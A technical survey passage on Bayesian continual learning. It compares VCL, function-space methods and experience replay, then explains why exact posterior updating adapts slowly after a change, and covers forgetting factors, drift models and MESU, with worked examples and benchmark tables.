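Suppose the two-weight network that predicts the product a · b has old means a = 2 and b = 3, both with standard deviation 0.1, and training swaps the means to a = 3 and b = 2. VCL's penalty is 1²/(2 × 0.01) = 50 nats for each weight, or 100 in total. But the function-space penalty is zero, because the prediction is still 6 and its variance is still 0.01 × (2² + 3²) = 0.13.

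The penalty applies only at the selected inputs, so the method depends heavily on having inputs from old tasks. On single-head Split MNIST, it scored 92.9% with 40 stored examples per task, 51.4% with one example per class, and 20.2% with none. With separate heads and no stored examples, it scored 99.6%. Function-space inference, like VCL, can therefore score highly with either stored examples or separate heads. FRCL, an earlier function-space method, gives each task its own output weights, so it can't be tested with a single head.

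The 92.9% result also needs independent confirmation. *Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference via Gaussian Mixture Approximation* tried to reproduce it but obtained 41.1% with 256 stored examples per task. The matching figure in Kessler and colleagues is not independent, because Rudner co-authored that paper and ran those experiments. The failed reproduction used only 20 passes per task, so short training may explain part of the gap.

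### A posterior over class prototypes

The prototype model of Kessler and colleagues uses Bayesian inference for only a small part of the problem. An ordinary neural network, the encoder, turns each image into a list of 128 numbers, called its encoding. The model treats the encodings in each class as Gaussian, centered on a prototype, which is the unknown class mean. It assigns a new image to the class that makes its encoding most probable, after allowing for how common each class is.

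The update for a prototype is the same as in the running example, with each new image of the class as one observation. New classes get new prototypes. These updates are exact, with no projection, as long as the encoder stays the same.

But the encoder does change, because the learner trains it by gradient descent on every task. Old prototypes would then describe encodings that the network no longer produces. The encoder has no posterior of its own to limit this change, so the learner mixes 200 stored examples from each earlier task into the training data. This replay keeps the encoder stable and the prototypes up to date.

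On Split CIFAR-10, the model trained in 384 seconds and reached 55.8%, while function-space inference took more than 12 hours and reached 50.9%. Kessler and colleagues present the model as a simple baseline, and it is a good one for class-incremental problems where storing some data is acceptable.

### A 2025 comparison with plain replay

If stored examples do most of the work, a learner that simply replays them should perform well without any Bayesian machinery. *Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference via Gaussian Mixture Approximation* includes such a learner. Experience replay mixes stored examples into ordinary training and keeps a single setting of the weights. All the methods below that store data keep 256 examples per task. The first two columns use a fully connected network, and the last uses a convolutional one:

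| Method | Stores data | Split MNIST, ten digits | Split MNIST, even or odd | Split CIFAR-10, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | no | 19.9% | 55.0% | 19.3% |
| VCL | no | 10.2% | 61.0% | 10.0% |
| Function-space, old posterior as prior | yes | 41.1% | 80.9% | 18.7% |
| VCL objective, original prior | yes | 43.6% | 94.2% | 20.3% |
| Experience replay | yes | 90.5% | 94.9% | 43.9% |
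| Function-space, original prior | yes | 92.3% | 96.0% | 45.5% |

Plain replay comes within two points of the best method in every column. The two function-space rows use the same number of stored examples, but the version that keeps the original prior and trains directly on those examples does far better than the one that passes on its posterior. Together with Farquhar and Gal's ablation, these results make experience replay an essential comparison for any Bayesian method with a coreset, because an improvement over plain VCL may come only from the stored data.

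The low scores for the VCL objective with stored data are harder to interpret. On ten digits, it reached less than half the accuracy of plain replay with the same examples. Short training is a likely cause, as it is for plain VCL in this experiment.

### Retention without either aid

The best evidence for the propagated posterior comes from Permuted MNIST. VCL reached 90% accuracy with one head, no stored data and no information about the task, and longer training raised this to 93%. Farquhar and Gal confirmed that VCL does well on this benchmark without a coreset, and that the coreset-only version does worse. Rudner and colleagues obtained 87.5% for VCL without stored data, compared with 84.1% for their own function-space method under the same restriction. Neither separate heads nor stored examples can explain these results, so the posterior over the weights must have retained a good deal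 about earlier tasks.

Farquhar and Gal accept the result but call the benchmark an unrealistic best case. Scrambled digits look nothing like the digits from earlier tasks, so a network's first predictions on them are uncertain instead of confidently wrong. Farquhar and Gal trained a network on one task and measured the entropy of its predictions early in training on a second. Higher entropy means less confidence. The average was 0.453 when the second task permuted the pixels and 0.003 when it introduced new digits. Confident mistakes produce large gradients in the output layer, which outweigh the prior's influence. Permuted images produce smaller gradients, so the prior has more influence throughout training.

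However, VCL also reduces forgetting on images that aren't scrambled. When the learner classifies digits as even or odd, every task uses the same labels, so new labels can't displace old ones. VCL then scores 61.0%, modestly above the 55.0% for a learner with no protection, as the table above shows. The figures are 71.2% and 62.0% with a convolutional network, and 79.8% and 64.5% when a pre-trained network supplies fixed features and only the last layer learns. These gains come from the posterior alone, although experience replay scores above 90% in all three cases.

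Class-incremental learning is the setting where VCL's posterior helps least, but exact propagation can work even there. *Variance Restoration over Covariance Rank* (2026) studies learners that apply ridge regression to features from a frozen, pre-trained image network. These learners carry forward two running totals. The matrix Σ_t adds up the products of every pair of features, and Γ_t adds up the features of the examples in each class. With a penalty γ and the identity matrix I, the output weights are

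W_t = (Σ_t + γI)⁻¹ · Γ_t

This is the posterior mean of Bayesian linear regression, and Σ_t + γI is proportional to the posterior precision. Each batch adds to the totals, so the order of the classes makes no difference. The learner needs no stored images or separate heads.

The drawback is that the size of Σ_t grows with the square of the number of features. The paper's method, CORE-ACL, keeps the diagonal of Σ_t exactly and compresses the remaining entries into a few directions. On five class-incremental benchmarks, it came within 0.09 percentage points of the full matrix while storing 90.7% less.

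VCL on frozen features scored only 25.2% on class-incremental Split MNIST, so freezing the features doesn't by itself prevent forgetting. Ridge regression avoids the problem because squared error gives it an exact posterior, whereas VCL has to approximate the posterior of a classifier that outputs probabilities. Ridge regression's posterior is no longer exact once the features change, because the totals in Σ_t and Γ_t were computed from the old features.

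## Why exact updating is slow to follow a change

Ridge regression on fixed features retains what it has learned because every batch adds to the same running totals. Once the data change, those totals slow its adjustment to the new data, and a better approximation of the posterior would not help. The running example with one unknown number shows this clearly because its updates are exact.

### The running example after a jump

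Suppose the first 100 observations average −1. With the N(0,1) prior and a noise variance of 1, the posterior mean is −100/101, or about −0.99, and the precision is 101. The true value then jumps to +1, and later observations average +1. After n of them, the posterior mean is

m = (n − 100) / (n + 101)

The first new observation has a weight of 1/102, so it moves the mean only from −0.99 to −0.97.

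| New observations | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Distance from +1, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.99 | 0.100 | 20 |
| 10 | −0.81 | 0.095 | 19 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.071 | 14 |
| 301 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 10 |
| 1,909 | 0.90 | 0.022 | 4.5 |

The learner's mean needs 100 new observations to reach 0 and about 1,900 to reach 0.9. Its stated uncertainty is also wrong throughout, because the standard deviation keeps shrinking while the mean is still far from the truth. The true value, +1, comes within two standard deviations of the mean only after about 10,000 new observations.

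Over the first 100 one-step-ahead predictions after the jump, the exact learner's expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise adds up to about 200. A learner that restarted from the original prior at the jump would accumulate about 5. The exact learner does much worse because it still uses the old observations, which were accurate when they arrived but no longer describe the data.

After N old observations and n new ones, the estimate has covered roughly n/(N + n) of the distance to the new value. Covering half the distance takes N new observations and covering nine tenths takes 9N, so the delay is proportional to the length of the history. If a sensor sends one reading a minute and its mean jumps after a day, the estimate needs another day to get halfway, compared with another year if the jump comes after a year.

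The learner responds less to each successive change. If the true value switches between −1 and +1 after every 100 observations, the estimate is back at 0 after ten blocks of 100, and the eleventh block moves it by only 0.09.

### Why precision keeps growing

With noise of variance σ² and an initial precision P_0, the update rules of the running example become

P_t = P_0 + t/σ²

m_t − m_{t−1} = (y_t − m_{t−1}) / (σ²P_0 + t)

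Precision grows in proportion to the amount of data, so the step for a given prediction error shrinks like 1/t. The formula for the precision does not include the observed value y_t, so an observation twenty standard deviations from the mean raises the precision as much as one the learner predicted perfectly.

In some other models, a surprise can widen the posterior for a while. Suppose a learner starts with a uniform prior on a coin's probability of heads and sees ten heads in a row. A tail then raises the posterior standard deviation from 0.077 to 0.096. But the learner has now seen more flips, so the next flip still has less weight than the last.

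Kessler and colleagues derive a similar rule for a neural network by approximating it as linear in each weight. Each example adds g²/σ² to a weight's precision, where g is the sensitivity of the output to that weight. Weights that strongly affect the output quickly become harder to change, while those that have had no effect remain as easy to change as before. Their derivation also assumes that the best weights can change slightly between steps, which plain posterior propagation does not.

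Networks whose weights take only two values can become slow to change in a similar way. The posterior for such a weight is a single probability, and evidence adds to its log-odds. If 100 examples each favour one value by 0.2 nats, the odds return to even only after 100 equally strong examples favour the other value. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) warns that updating can become rigid as it approaches this full accumulation of evidence. In robot control, *ARCADE* (2025) warns that recursive Bayesian updates may carry outdated information across a change of regime.

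*Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* provides the clearest test of this loss of flexibility in an ordinary network. Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units on 200 Permuted MNIST tasks in a row. They show that without forgetting, the variance of a weight eventually falls as 1/(Ht), where H is the curvature of the loss for that weight. They compared their own method, which discards old evidence, with others including FOO-VB Diagonal, which applies approximate Bayesian updates with no forgetting. By the end of the sequence, FOO-VB Diagonal's accuracy on recent tasks had fallen to about 70%, while their method's had stayed at about 90%.

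Bonnet and colleagues call this failure catastrophic remembering. However, FOO-VB Diagonal had the higher average accuracy over all 200 tasks, so it retained old tasks better even though it tracked changes worse. It uses a mean-field Gaussian, and this approximation may account for some of the lost accuracy. The running example shows that the slowdown would occur even without an approximation.

Precision can also grow when no new information arrives. When Bonnet and colleagues trained FOO-VB Diagonal on a stream of the same MNIST images for 1,000 passes, its weight variances collapsed and its uncertainty no longer separated digits from unfamiliar images. The update treated every pass as independent evidence, although the images were repeated. In the running example, processing the same observation 1,000 times would give a precision of 1,001 instead of the correct value of 2.

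### Two simulated changepoints

Kessler and colleagues ran the one-number model on two streams whose observations come first from a Gaussian centred at −1 and then from one centred at +1. One stream has 110 observations from each Gaussian, and the other has 20 from the first and 200 from the second. On both streams, the estimate fits the first task well and then drifts towards the average of all the data.

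With a prior variance and noise variance of 1, and ignoring the random noise, the updates give:

| Observations before and after the change | Estimate at the change | Final estimate | Final distance from −1 | Final distance from +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 and 110 | −0.99 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 and 200 | −0.95 | 0.81 | 1.81 | 0.19 |

Kessler and colleagues want the learner to do well on both tasks, so they see forgetting in both simulations and more of it in the second. If the goal is to track the current value, the second result is much better, because the estimate has nearly reached that value. It got that close because the history before the change was short. After 2,000 old observations, the same 200 new ones would have left the estimate at about −0.82.

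In the balanced stream, the learner does poorly by either standard. Its final estimate of 0 is equally far from both values, and few long stretches of the stream average 0. Yet the learner's posterior standard deviation is only 0.067.

### The best single description of the pooled data

Exact updating gives the same posterior as training on all the data at once. If the data change in a way the model can't represent, the posterior therefore moves to a compromise between the regimes and no longer describes any one of them. As data accumulate, it concentrates on the parameter setting that gives the pooled data the highest average log-probability.

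Bayesian updating without any adaptation can be useless when the decision boundary rotates over time. In *Continual Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks for Non-Stationary Data*, Kurle and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to such data this way, and the model's weights shrank towards zero.

Geometry explains the shrinkage. Suppose there are two inputs, spread evenly in all directions, and the label depends on which side of a line through the origin a point falls. The correct weights point at right angles to the line. If the line turns at a steady speed, the fitted weights point along the average of all the correct directions so far, which is halfway between the original direction and the current one. The more the correct directions disagree, the shorter their average becomes:

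| Turn so far | Angle between fitted and current direction | Length of the average direction | Accuracy on current data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 45° | 0.90 | 75% |
| 180° | 90° | 0.64 | 50% |
| 270° | 135° | 0.30 | 25% |
| 360° | none (weights are zero) | 0 | 50% |

After the line has made three quarters of a turn, the model is worse than guessing. After a full turn, every point has spent half the time on each side of the line, so the best fixed prediction is 50% everywhere. The posterior for the weights is then centred on zero, and it keeps narrowing around that value as the data accumulate.

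In each of these examples, Bayes' rule works as intended, but the assumption that one parameter setting produced all the data is false. The prior gives a change zero probability, so no amount of evidence can raise it. In the running example, suppose 100 observations at −1 are followed by 100 at +1. A model with a separate θ for each half gives these data a log-probability about 97 nats higher than the single-θ model does, which is overwhelming evidence for a change that the single-θ model cannot represent. The usual fixes either discount old evidence or add the possibility of change to the model.

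### When one setting could fit every regime

A change in the data doesn't always make the model misspecified. Suppose each observation in the running example comes with an input z, which is −1 before the jump and +1 after it, and the model predicts θ · z. The value θ = 1 then fits both regimes. After 100 observations at −1, the posterior mean of θ is 0.99, so the learner predicts 0.99 for the first observation after the jump. The high precision that slowed the original learner now helps, because the old data support the right prediction in the new regime.

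An input can also help by keeping the regimes separate. If the model has one parameter for z = −1 and another for z = +1, the second parameter still has a precision of 1 when the jump comes. One observation then moves it halfway to the new value and leaves the estimate for the old regime unchanged. The method in *Probabilistic Hash Embeddings for Online Learning of Categorical Features* (Li, Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy, 2026) benefits from a similar separation. It learns numerical representations of categories such as usernames, and a new name mostly updates parameters that few old names share. Li et al. also note that the meaning of an existing category can change over time. Exact updating would then average the old meaning with the new one, unless another input distinguished them.

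Kessler and colleagues suggest a mixture model for their two-task stream because it could represent both means. The model would then retain both means, but it would not track which one is current. After equal numbers of observations at −1 and +1, a mixture that treats each observation as an independent draw gives each component a probability of about one half. Its average prediction is therefore about 0, even if the most recent observations were a long run at +1. To track the current mean, the learner must also model how long regimes last or receive an input that identifies the current regime.

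Large neural networks can often fit many regimes with a single weight setting if the inputs reveal which regime applies. Kessler and colleagues could confirm this for the network in their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo experiment only because they had the data from every task. A learner on a live stream can't confirm it, because a future batch may contradict the old ones in a way that no available input explains.

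### Can an exact Bayesian learner forget?

*Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact Bayesian learners do not forget, even when their model is misspecified. Kessler and colleagues conclude from their changepoint simulations that a misspecified model can forget despite exact inference. These results are compatible because the two papers define forgetting differently.

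Kessler and colleagues define forgetting as doing worse on an earlier task after training on a later one. In the simulations, the squared error on the first task, beyond the noise, rises from almost 0 to 1 in the balanced case and to about 3.3 in the unbalanced case.

Sanati and colleagues define forgetting as a loss of self-consistency. They take the learner's predictions about future data, let the learner train for k steps on outcomes drawn from its own predictions, and average the resulting predictions over many such runs. Since the simulated outcomes contain nothing that the learner didn't already know, the average should match the original predictions. Any difference is a loss of information, and its size is the learner's propensity to forget:

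Γ_k = D( original predictions ‖ average predictions after k simulated updates )

D is a measure of divergence such as KL. For an exact Bayesian learner, Γ_k is always zero. In the running example, the posterior after the first observation is N(0.5, 0.5), so the learner predicts the next observation from N(0.5, 1.5). If it draws y from this distribution and updates, its new mean is (1 + y)/3 and its new variance is 1/3. Over many draws, the new means average 0.5 and have variance 1.5/9 = 1/6. The average of the new posteriors therefore has mean 0.5 and variance 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, the same as the posterior before the update.

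The general proof uses the same cancellation. Averaging the updated posterior over the learner's own predictions gives

∫ p(θ | y) · p(y) dy = ∫ p(y | θ) · p(θ) dy = p(θ)

The calculation of Γ_k uses observations simulated by the learner, not the real data, so misspecification does not affect it. Just before the jump, the learner simulates observations near −1, which on average leave its beliefs unchanged. The real observations near +1 then pull the estimate away from −1 and raise the error on the old regime, but Γ_k stays at zero throughout.

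Sanati and colleagues separate the two ideas because they want a measure that does not confuse losing information with changing a belief for good reason. For example, if a fair coin lands heads ten times and then tails, the tails may surprise the learner, but it hasn't lost the information from the heads. They also object that task accuracy combines forgetting with backward transfer, in which new learning improves performance on old tasks.

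But self-consistency is a weak guarantee, because even a learner that never updates has a propensity of zero. An exact learner can also lose information that its model treats as irrelevant. In the running example, 100 observations at −1 followed by 100 at +1 give the posterior N(0, 1/201), the same as 200 observations at 0, so the posterior does not record that there were two regimes. Γ_k does not measure this loss because the model's predictions never depended on the order of the data.

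The proof does not apply to VCL and LP, because each projection can break the cancellation. A positive propensity in either method would therefore suggest approximation or unfinished training, regardless of any change in the data. Sanati and colleagues estimate this propensity for ordinary neural networks by copying the network, training each copy for up to 40 steps on labels that it generates itself, and comparing the predictions. They found some forgetting in every deep-learning setting they tried, including streams with no change, and it rose sharply at the boundary between two tasks.

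Less forgetting was not always better. When network size and optimiser momentum were varied on a fixed regression task, the runs that learned fastest were not those that forgot least. Honkela and Valpola had also found that discounting helped an approximate learner on stationary data. After a change, even an exact learner can benefit from discarding evidence, as the fresh start in the running example shows. Γ_k doesn't measure that benefit, so comparing how well learners track a change still requires the one-step-ahead error.

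## Bayesian forgetting and drift: discounting old evidence at a fixed rate

An exact learner adapts slowly to change because every past observation keeps its full weight. Bayesian forgetting shrinks that weight by the same fraction at every step, without any model of how or when the parameters change. Control engineers have used forgetting for decades to estimate the parameters of running machines. Kulhavý and Zarrop gave it a general Bayesian form in *On a general concept of forgetting* (1993).

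### Deriving the forgetting step

Before batch t arrives, the learner has two candidate distributions for the current parameters. If nothing has changed since the last batch, the old posterior q_{t−1} is still right. If the parameters have moved in some unknown way, a wider distribution, usually the original prior p_0, is safer. Kárný (2025), in *Optimized Geometric Pooling of Probabilities for Information Fusion and Forgetting*, treats these as two hypotheses and calls the second pessimistic because it allows that all the data so far may be irrelevant.

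The learner looks for a single distribution g that stays close to both. Azizi and Quinn (2015), in *Approximate Bayesian Filtering Using Stabilized Forgetting*, follow Kulhavý and Zarrop in minimising a weighted sum of two KL divergences:

λ · KL( g ‖ q_{t−1} ) + (1 − λ) · KL( g ‖ p_0 )

Written out, this is the average under g of log g − λ log q_{t−1} − (1 − λ) log p_0. Up to a constant, that is the KL divergence from g to the normalised product of q_{t−1} to the power λ and p_0 to the power 1 − λ. The divergence is smallest when the two are equal, so the best g is that product. Bayes' rule then adds the new batch:

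q_t(θ) ∝ p(D_t | θ) · q_{t−1}(θ)^λ · p_0(θ)^(1−λ)

Engineers call this stabilised forgetting. Without the prior term, it is exponential forgetting. At λ = 1 both reduce to posterior propagation.

Unrolling the recursion gives

q_t(θ) ∝ p_0(θ) · p(D_t | θ) · p(D_{t−1} | θ)^λ · p(D_{t−2} | θ)^(λ²) ⋯

The prior keeps its full strength, while a batch k steps old counts λ^k times as much as a new one. These weights add up to 1 + λ + λ² + ⋯ = 1/(1 − λ), which is the learner's effective memory, measured in batches. It is 10 batches at λ = 0.9 and 100 at λ = 0.99. For the same λ, the effective memory therefore covers 100 times as many examples when each batch contains 100 examples instead of one.

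When batches arrive at irregular times, Kurle and colleagues replace λ with λ^(Δ/τ), where Δ is the time since the last batch and τ is a fixed unit of time. If λ is 0.9 per day, a three-day gap leaves the old evidence with 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 of its weight. Three one-day steps without data would give the same result, so the amount forgotten depends only on elapsed time.

If the learner swaps the arguments in both divergences, the best compromise becomes the ordinary mixture λq_{t−1} + (1 − λ)p_0, which is exact if the parameters are redrawn from the prior with probability 1 − λ at each step. But a mixture of two Gaussians isn't a Gaussian, and the number of components grows with every batch. The product of powers avoids both problems. Azizi and Quinn show that it keeps the updates conjugate for a wide class of models, including every exponential-family model with a conjugate prior. For example, take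 a coin with a prior worth one head and one tail, and let λ = 0.9. A learner with a count of 51 for each would reduce both counts to 0.9 × 51 + 0.1 × 1 = 46 before adding the next flip.

Forgetting fits into VCL just as easily. The objective becomes

E_q[ log p(D_t | θ) ] − λ · KL( q ‖ q_{t−1} ) − (1 − λ) · KL( q ‖ p_0 )

The two KL weights add up to one. Keeping only the first KL term, as some implementations do, gives the β-weighted objective of Generalized VCL, which doesn't forget. In LP, forgetting multiplies the old quadratic penalty by λ and adds a penalty, with weight 1 − λ, for moving away from the prior mean.

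### The running example at λ = 0.9

For a Gaussian with prior mean m_0 and prior precision P_0, and noise of variance 1, the update is

P_t = λP_{t−1} + (1 − λ)P_0 + 1

m_t = [ λP_{t−1}m_{t−1} + (1 − λ)P_0m_0 + y_t ] / P_t

Without the prior term, the precision settles at 10, the solution of P = 0.9P + 1. Every new observation then has a weight of 0.1, however long the stream has run. After a jump, the average error shrinks by a tenth at each step, so it halves in about seven steps.

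With the N(0,1) prior, the precision settles at 11 instead. The estimate approaches its resting point at the same rate, but that point is 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 times the true mean, because the prior counts as one observation of zero against an effective memory of ten observations. Under exact updating this bias would fade as data accumulated, but with forgetting it is permanent.

Now take the jump from the previous section, in which 100 observations averaging −1 precede observations averaging +1:

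| New observations | Exact updating | Forgetting, no prior term | Forgetting, with prior term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.99 | −1.00 | −0.91 |
| 10 | −0.81 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 20 | −0.66 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 50 | −0.33 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Over the first 100 predictions after the jump, the expected squared error beyond the noise totals about 26 for either form of forgetting, compared with 200 for exact updating. The stated uncertainty also recovers sooner. With forgetting but no prior term, the true value is back within two standard deviations of the mean after 11 observations instead of 10,000.

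### Lag against noise

Forgetting makes the estimate less accurate when nothing changes. An average over ten observations is noisier than an average over a thousand, and a learner that always discounts the past never gets beyond its effective memory. Without the prior term, the variance of the estimate around a constant θ settles at (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) times the noise variance:

| λ | Effective memory | Steps to halve the error after a jump | Variance around a constant θ |
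|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.053 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.0005 |

The best λ depends on the size and frequency of the changes. For jumps of size J every T steps, with noise variance 1, the total error is smallest when 1 − λ is roughly J/√T. If θ switches between −1 and +1, the best λ is about 0.8 for a switch every 100 steps and about 0.98 for a switch every 10,000 steps. On a live stream, neither J nor T is known in advance, so some methods learn the rate from the data.

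Azizi and Quinn illustrate the same dependence with a model of waiting times whose rate varies. They use λ = 0.9 when the rate varies slowly and λ = 0.2 when it varies fast. In both cases, the true rate stays mostly within one standard deviation of the learner's estimate. At λ = 0.2 the effective memory is only 1.25 observations, so the learner relies almost entirely on the latest one.

Another argument for forgetting applies even when θ is constant. *Approximate Bayesian recursive estimation*, an earlier paper by Kárný, concludes that a learner that approximates its posterior at every step needs some forgetting, because approximation errors otherwise accumulate. Honkela and Valpola saw this in their signal-separation test. In the running example at λ = 0.9, an error left in the mean by unfinished training shrinks by a tenth at every later step, while under exact updating it shrinks only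 in proportion to 1/t.

### When the data carry no information

Dropping the prior term removes the permanent bias but causes trouble when a stretch of data carries no information about some parameter. Exponential forgetting keeps multiplying that parameter's precision by λ, and no new information replaces what is lost. In the running example, 50 such steps reduce the precision from 10 to 0.05, which is a variance of 19. The next observation then gets a weight of 0.95, so the estimate jumps almost all the way to a single noisy value. After 100 empty steps, the variance is almost 4,000.

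With the prior term, the precision falls only towards the prior's value of 1, so the learner never becomes less certain than it was at the start. After 50 steps without observations, the precision is 1.05 and the next observation gets a weight of 0.49. Kárný gives this limit as the reason for keeping the prior term.

This problem is common in neural networks. If a pixel is black in every recent image, those images provide no information about the weights attached to it. Under exponential forgetting, the variance of those weights keeps growing, and if the pixel later lights up, the sampled weights can add a lot of noise to the prediction.

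According to *Online system identification method using modified regularized exponential forgetting* (2013), exponential forgetting can also reach the limit of numerical stability when the inputs change little over around 100,000 steps, causing estimation to stop early. The paper's regularised form of forgetting is meant to prevent this.

Even with the prior term, a learner can lose old evidence that new data don't replace. Suppose it once determined two weights precisely, but its recent data depend only on their sum. Stabilised forgetting replaces the old evidence about the sum with new evidence, but steadily returns the difference between the weights to the prior, even though the data gave no reason to think the difference had changed. Directional forgetting avoids this by discounting old evidence only about the combinations of parameters that the new data inform. *Forgetting Strategies*,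 the documentation of the bayesianbandits software library, notes that the prior term and directional forgetting solve separate problems and can be combined. Parkum, Poulsen and Holst (1992), in *Recursive forgetting algorithms*, had earlier analysed a general scheme that lets the amount of forgetting differ between parameters and over time.

Kárný illustrates his version, restricted forgetting, with a system that moves among four states. Each state has its own list of probabilities for the next move. When the system leaves state 2, the learner discounts and updates only the list for state 2. This preserves what it knows about rarely visited states, even when that knowledge is outdated. If the probabilities for state 4 change while the system is elsewhere, the learner still has full confidence in the old ones when the system returns.

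### Letting the weights drift instead

A drift model builds change into the probability model by giving the parameters a time index, θ_t, and a rule for how they move between batches. Before each update, the learner widens its posterior to allow for this movement. When the model is linear and Gaussian, the Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving quantities, gives the exact updates.

A Wiener process, or random walk, adds an independent Gaussian step of variance Q to each weight. The mean stays the same and the variance V becomes V + Q. In the running example, forgetting without the prior term settles into exactly the same updates as a random walk with

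Q = (1 − λ)² / λ

At λ = 0.9, Q is 0.011, so the learner behaves as if θ moved by about 0.1 per step. *On-Line Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems* shows more generally that a Kalman filter's dependence on past data decays exponentially whenever the movement affects every direction of the hidden state. Without any movement, a forecast may depend equally on the whole past. Some economic forecasters use the forgetting factor in place of an explicit drift model. *Forgetting Approaches to Improve Forecasting* describes the factor as a way to stop a Kalman filter from converging.

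Azizi and Quinn compared forgetting with the exact Kalman filter over 1,000 simulated runs, with λ at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The Kalman filter tracked best, as it must when its drift model is the true one, but λ = 0.9 also did well. They attribute this to the hidden quantity moving slowly, which is hard to reconcile with their settings, where the variance of each movement equals the noise variance. For a plain random walk with those variances, the formula above gives a best λ of about 0.38.

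The Wiener process has no stationary distribution, so its variance also grows without limit when the data are uninformative, but linearly instead of exponentially. With Q = 0.011, 50 steps of uninformative data raise the variance from 0.1 to 0.66, whereas exponential forgetting raises it to 19.

An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process adds a pull towards the prior mean. Between batches, the distance of each weight from that mean shrinks by a factor a, and fresh noise of variance (1 − a²)V_0 is added, where V_0 is the prior variance. The learner's belief changes to

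mean: m_0 + a(m − m_0)

variance: a²V + (1 − a²)V_0

If no data arrive, the belief returns to the prior, as it does under stabilised forgetting. The two methods differ in what they average. Stabilised forgetting takes a weighted average of precisions, and the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process takes one of variances. The difference is large for weights that the data have determined well. Here is one step for two weights that both have a mean of 1 and an N(0,1) prior:

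| Step | Weight with precision 2 | Weight with precision 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilised forgetting, λ = 0.9 | mean 0.95, precision 1.9 | mean 1.00, precision 90.1 |
| Wiener process, Q = 0.1 | mean 1.00, precision 1.7 | mean 1.00, precision 9.1 |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck, a² = 0.9 | mean 0.95, precision 1.8 | mean 0.95, precision 9.2 |

All three have about the same effect on the loosely held weight. For the firmly held one, forgetting removes about a tenth of the precision, while drift removes nine tenths, because a random walk that moves every weight by the same amount makes precise knowledge go out of date fastest.

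Forgetting therefore gives every weight the same memory, counted in batches, whereas under drift a weight's memory depends on how much precision each batch adds. For the random walk with Q = 0.011, the effective memory is 10 batches if each batch adds 1 to a weight's precision, about 1.6 if each adds 100, and about 95 if each adds 0.01. Curvature differs enormously between weights in a neural network, so the two methods can behave very differently there even after tuning. Which is better depends on how the weights move, and nobody knows that for a neural network.

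### Tests on a rotating boundary and three real streams

Kurle and colleagues added Bayesian forgetting and an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process to their Bayesian networks. They tested the networks on the rotating decision boundary and on three data sets that change over time. The tasks in these data sets are to predict the type of forest from features of the terrain (Covertype), whether it will rain (Weather), and which gas is present from chemical sensors whose readings drift as they age (Gas Sensor).

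In the rotating-boundary case, exact updating pulled the weights towards zero. Forgetting prevents this because the average then covers only recent directions. By the same geometry as before, if the boundary turns by 1° per batch and λ is 0.9, the fitted direction settles about 9° behind the true one, which gives 95% accuracy on noise-free labels. At 10° per batch, the lag is 54° and accuracy is 70%. With a fixed forgetting rate, the error stays constant however long the rotation lasts, instead of growing, and its size depends on how fast the boundary turns relative to the length of the memory.

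Kurle and colleagues found that adapting to change improved predictions on non-stationary data across their experiments. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process did better than forgetting when the learner kept only a Gaussian, but it lost this advantage when they added the memory of raw examples.

One possible reason is that the methods treat stored examples differently. Forgetting can discount an example exactly by raising its true likelihood to a power. In a drift model, the example is evidence about the weights at the time it arrived, so relating it to the current weights requires an integral over all the changes that may have happened since. The Gaussian-only result may also reflect a larger increase in variance for weights that had little, which would help a posterior that has become overconfident through repeated projection. Both explanations are conjectures. When comparing baselines, the ranking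 of two adaptation methods can depend on whether the learner stores data.

### MESU: a window that turns into a forgetting factor

*Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* introduced Metaplasticity from Synaptic Uncertainty (MESU) to address catastrophic remembering. The derivation starts from a hard window, targeting the posterior given only the last N batches. To move the window forward, the learner must multiply the current posterior by the likelihood of the new batch and divide by the likelihood of the batch that drops out.

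The old batch is gone, so its likelihood has to be approximated. Bonnet and colleagues assume that every batch in the window contributed equally. The likelihood of the whole window is the old posterior divided by the prior, and one batch's share is the N-th root of that ratio. Dividing by this share gives

q_t(θ) ∝ p(D_t | θ) · q_{t−1}(θ)^(1−1/N) · p_0(θ)^(1/N)

MESU applies stabilised forgetting with λ = 1 − 1/N, where N is the effective memory. Its equal-contribution assumption removes a little of every old batch instead of all of the oldest one, so evidence fades exponentially, as it does in methods that decay old likelihoods. The MESU paper nevertheless contrasts MESU with those methods on the grounds that MESU drops obsolete tasks altogether.

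MESU doesn't minimise the full objective for each batch. It takes one small step per mini-batch, in which each weight's mean changes by

−σ² · (gradient of the expected loss) + σ²/(Nσ_0²) · (μ_0 − μ)

where μ_0 and σ_0² are the prior mean and variance. Both parts scale with σ², the weight's own variance. With a prior variance of 1 and N = 10, a weight of variance 0.5 returns 5% of the way to the prior at each step, and one of variance 0.01 only 0.1%. The forgetting thus differs from weight to weight, although N is a single global setting. With steady data of curvature H per batch, the variance settles at 1/(NH + 1/σ_0²). In the running example that is 1/11, matching the precision of 11 found earlier.

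In the 200-task Permuted MNIST test, MESU had a window of five tasks. The preprint of *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* gives these results at the end of the sequence. The last column measures how well each learner's uncertainty separates the latest digits from pictures of clothing, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing:

| Method | Uses task boundaries | Accuracy on the last five tasks | Separation from clothing |
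|---|---|---|---|
| MESU | no | 91.4% | 0.95 |
| Online EWC | yes | 88.5% | 0.86 |
| Synaptic intelligence | yes | 87.0% | 0.87 |
| FOO-VB Diagonal | no | 68.7% | 0.61 |
| EWC updated at every example | no | 65.7% | 0.90 |
| No protection | no | 55.4% | 0.86 |

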